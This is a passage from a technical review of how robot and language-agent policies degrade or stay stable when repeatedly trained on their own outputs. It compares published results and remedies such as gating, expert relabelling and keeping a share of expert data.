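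The other difference is that a policy's mistakes can have visible results, which helps the policy. A car that steers wrongly may leave the road, and engineers can use such outcomes to choose which runs to keep, as they do in success filtering. A generated sentence, by contrast, can enter the next training set without anyone finding out whether it was good.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence that data without such an outside check are less useful. They trained language-model agents on mixtures of real and synthetic data. When the synthetic data were environments written as code that has to run, it took about 9.4 synthetic items per real one for success to fall 5% below the level reached with real data alone. It took only 1.4 when the synthetic data were runs sampled from the policy itself. They explain that running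 the code exposes errors in an environment, while a policy's runs depend only on its own habits. However, they appear to have held the total amount of data constant, so adding synthetic runs also meant removing real ones. The result shows that a policy's own runs are poor substitutes for real ones, but it doesn't show that errors accumulate over rounds.

### Tests over several rounds

Few experiments have followed policies through several rounds of training on their own labels, and hardly any have continued beyond six. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct robot test. A model with 7 billion parameters controlled a simulated arm, starting with a success rate of about 60%. It went through three rounds of practising and then cloning its newest successful attempts. No expert data remained in the training set, so this was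 the replacement regime with a success filter.

On one set of ten tasks, average success fell from 59.3% to 45.5% over six rounds. In the two worst of several further runs, it ended at about 1% and 5%. Success filtering did not prevent this, although with exact probabilities it can never lower the success rate.

A mismatch in temperature probably contributed. The robot practised at a temperature of 1.6, which makes unlikely actions more common, and the policy then learned to reproduce those actions at a temperature of 1. Without a filter, a policy that chooses the better of two actions 90% of the time would choose it 80% of the time after one update and 63% after three. Errors passed from round to round here as the policy's behaviour became more varied, unlike in the bell curve example. Wang and colleagues deliberately used a training program they knew would make the policy worse, so the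 experiment shows that filtered self-training can fail badly, but not how often it does.

*ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested methods in which a language agent is its own teacher. After each run, the model summarises what it has learned. A frozen copy of the model sees this summary and provides the labels, and the student learns to act the same way without the summary. The updated student becomes the teacher for the next cycle. The table shows success on unfamiliar household tasks for a model with 8 billion parameters. OEL is one of the self-teaching methods, and ReSAIL is the paper's proposed remedy.

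| Training | Before | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning successful runs | 57.0% | 60.4% | 61.2% | 63.8% |
| OEL | 57.0% | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 57.0% | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

OEL helped at first and then did serious harm. To find out why, Jin and colleagues gave successive versions of a smaller model the same tasks with the same summaries. Later versions used the summaries less well, so the labels themselves were getting worse. ReSAIL penalises the student for changing how it acts when it does see a summary, and it concentrates training on the steps where the summary matters most. With OEL, the smaller model's final success rate was 38.5%. Concentrating training on those steps without the penalty raised success in the first cycle, but the final rate was still 37.8%. The final rate was 53.9% with the penalty alone and 67.2% with the full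 method.

Cloning successful runs was much more stable than OEL but did not always help. On a crafting game, the larger model's success rate fell from 64.0% to 58.7% over three cycles.

Other robot studies report no collapse. In *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026), the robot succeeded from a wider range of starting positions after each of three rounds, and the measure of that range rose from 79.7 to 94.5 overall. In *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), success peaked in the second of five rounds, then fell and partly recovered, but stayed above the starting level. For driving, the nearest comparison is RoaD, where collisions rose after the second collection of guided rollouts, possibly because of the longer training.

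*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeated training improved language models' first answers but made their answers less diverse and less reliable on unfamiliar problems. Average success can hide this loss of diversity, so a test over several training rounds should measure both.

### What breaks the loop

Wang and colleagues stopped the decline with a *gate*. After each round, the new policy and its predecessor attempted the same 200 newly drawn tasks, and the new policy was kept only if it did at least as well. Average success ended at 58.0% with the gate and 45.5% without it. Most of the benefit came from rejecting updates, since the gate could not make a bad training program useful.

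A gate can also miss a decline in performance. The measured difference between two policies varied by about 3.4 percentage points by chance, so a policy that is actually 3.4 points worse still passes about one time in six. In one run, which still cloned its own successes, success during practice fell from 58% to 3% over nine further rounds, while the surviving policy scored 64.5% in validation. Validation used the policy's most probable actions but practice sampled from all of them, so the gate tested different behaviour from that which produced the training data.

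Another remedy is to have an expert or a fixed teacher relabel the old states. This keeps useful records of rare situations and discards only the outdated labels, without passing on the learner's errors. If the learner instead relabels the whole pool with its latest policy, it erases the real labels. The regression then amounts to replacing all the data each round with a larger batch, and its error has no upper bound.

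Retaining expert data is the simplest remedy. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) adds 10% of a robot's original training data when the robot clones its own successes, to limit forgetting. Whether 10% is enough depends on the setting. That share nearly prevented the decline in Shumailov and colleagues' language model. But in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors kept building up when 10% of each round's data were fresh real samples, and there was moderate degradation even at 50%.

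### Keeping old data without keeping old mistakes

Accumulating data gives each new batch a weight of only 1/n, which limits the effect of the batch's errors but also of its improvements. This is why training on all past successes was so much slower in the earlier two-action example.

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of outdated rollouts from the effect of the amount of data. They ran a reinforcement learning method that learns from both successes and failures for twelve rounds. In one version, the latest policy produced the rollouts for each round. In the other, the original policy produced new rollouts each round. On new object placements, the first version ended 7.3 points higher on one set of tasks and 8.6 on the other, while the second ended below its starting level on both. The method is designed for rollouts from the current policy, so outdated ones might harm cloning less.

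An engineer can reduce the conflict by treating the two kinds of old data differently. Suppose the expert's original labels always receive a share q of the training weight, the newest self-labelled batch receives the rest, and the program deletes all other self-labelled data. In the regression, the error then settles at

c / (1 − (1 − q)²)

The limit is 5.3c when q = 10% and 1.33c when q = 50%. A q of about 37% gives the same limit as keeping everything, and none of the self-labelled data are more than one round old.

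For a policy, this protection covers only states that the expert visited. In the lane-keeping example, even if half of the training data come from the human, only 10 of every 310 off-centre labels do. Raising q is an inefficient fix because it mostly adds weight to driving near the centre. The engineer has to record the human recovering from off-centre positions, or judge the learner's actions there by what happens next.
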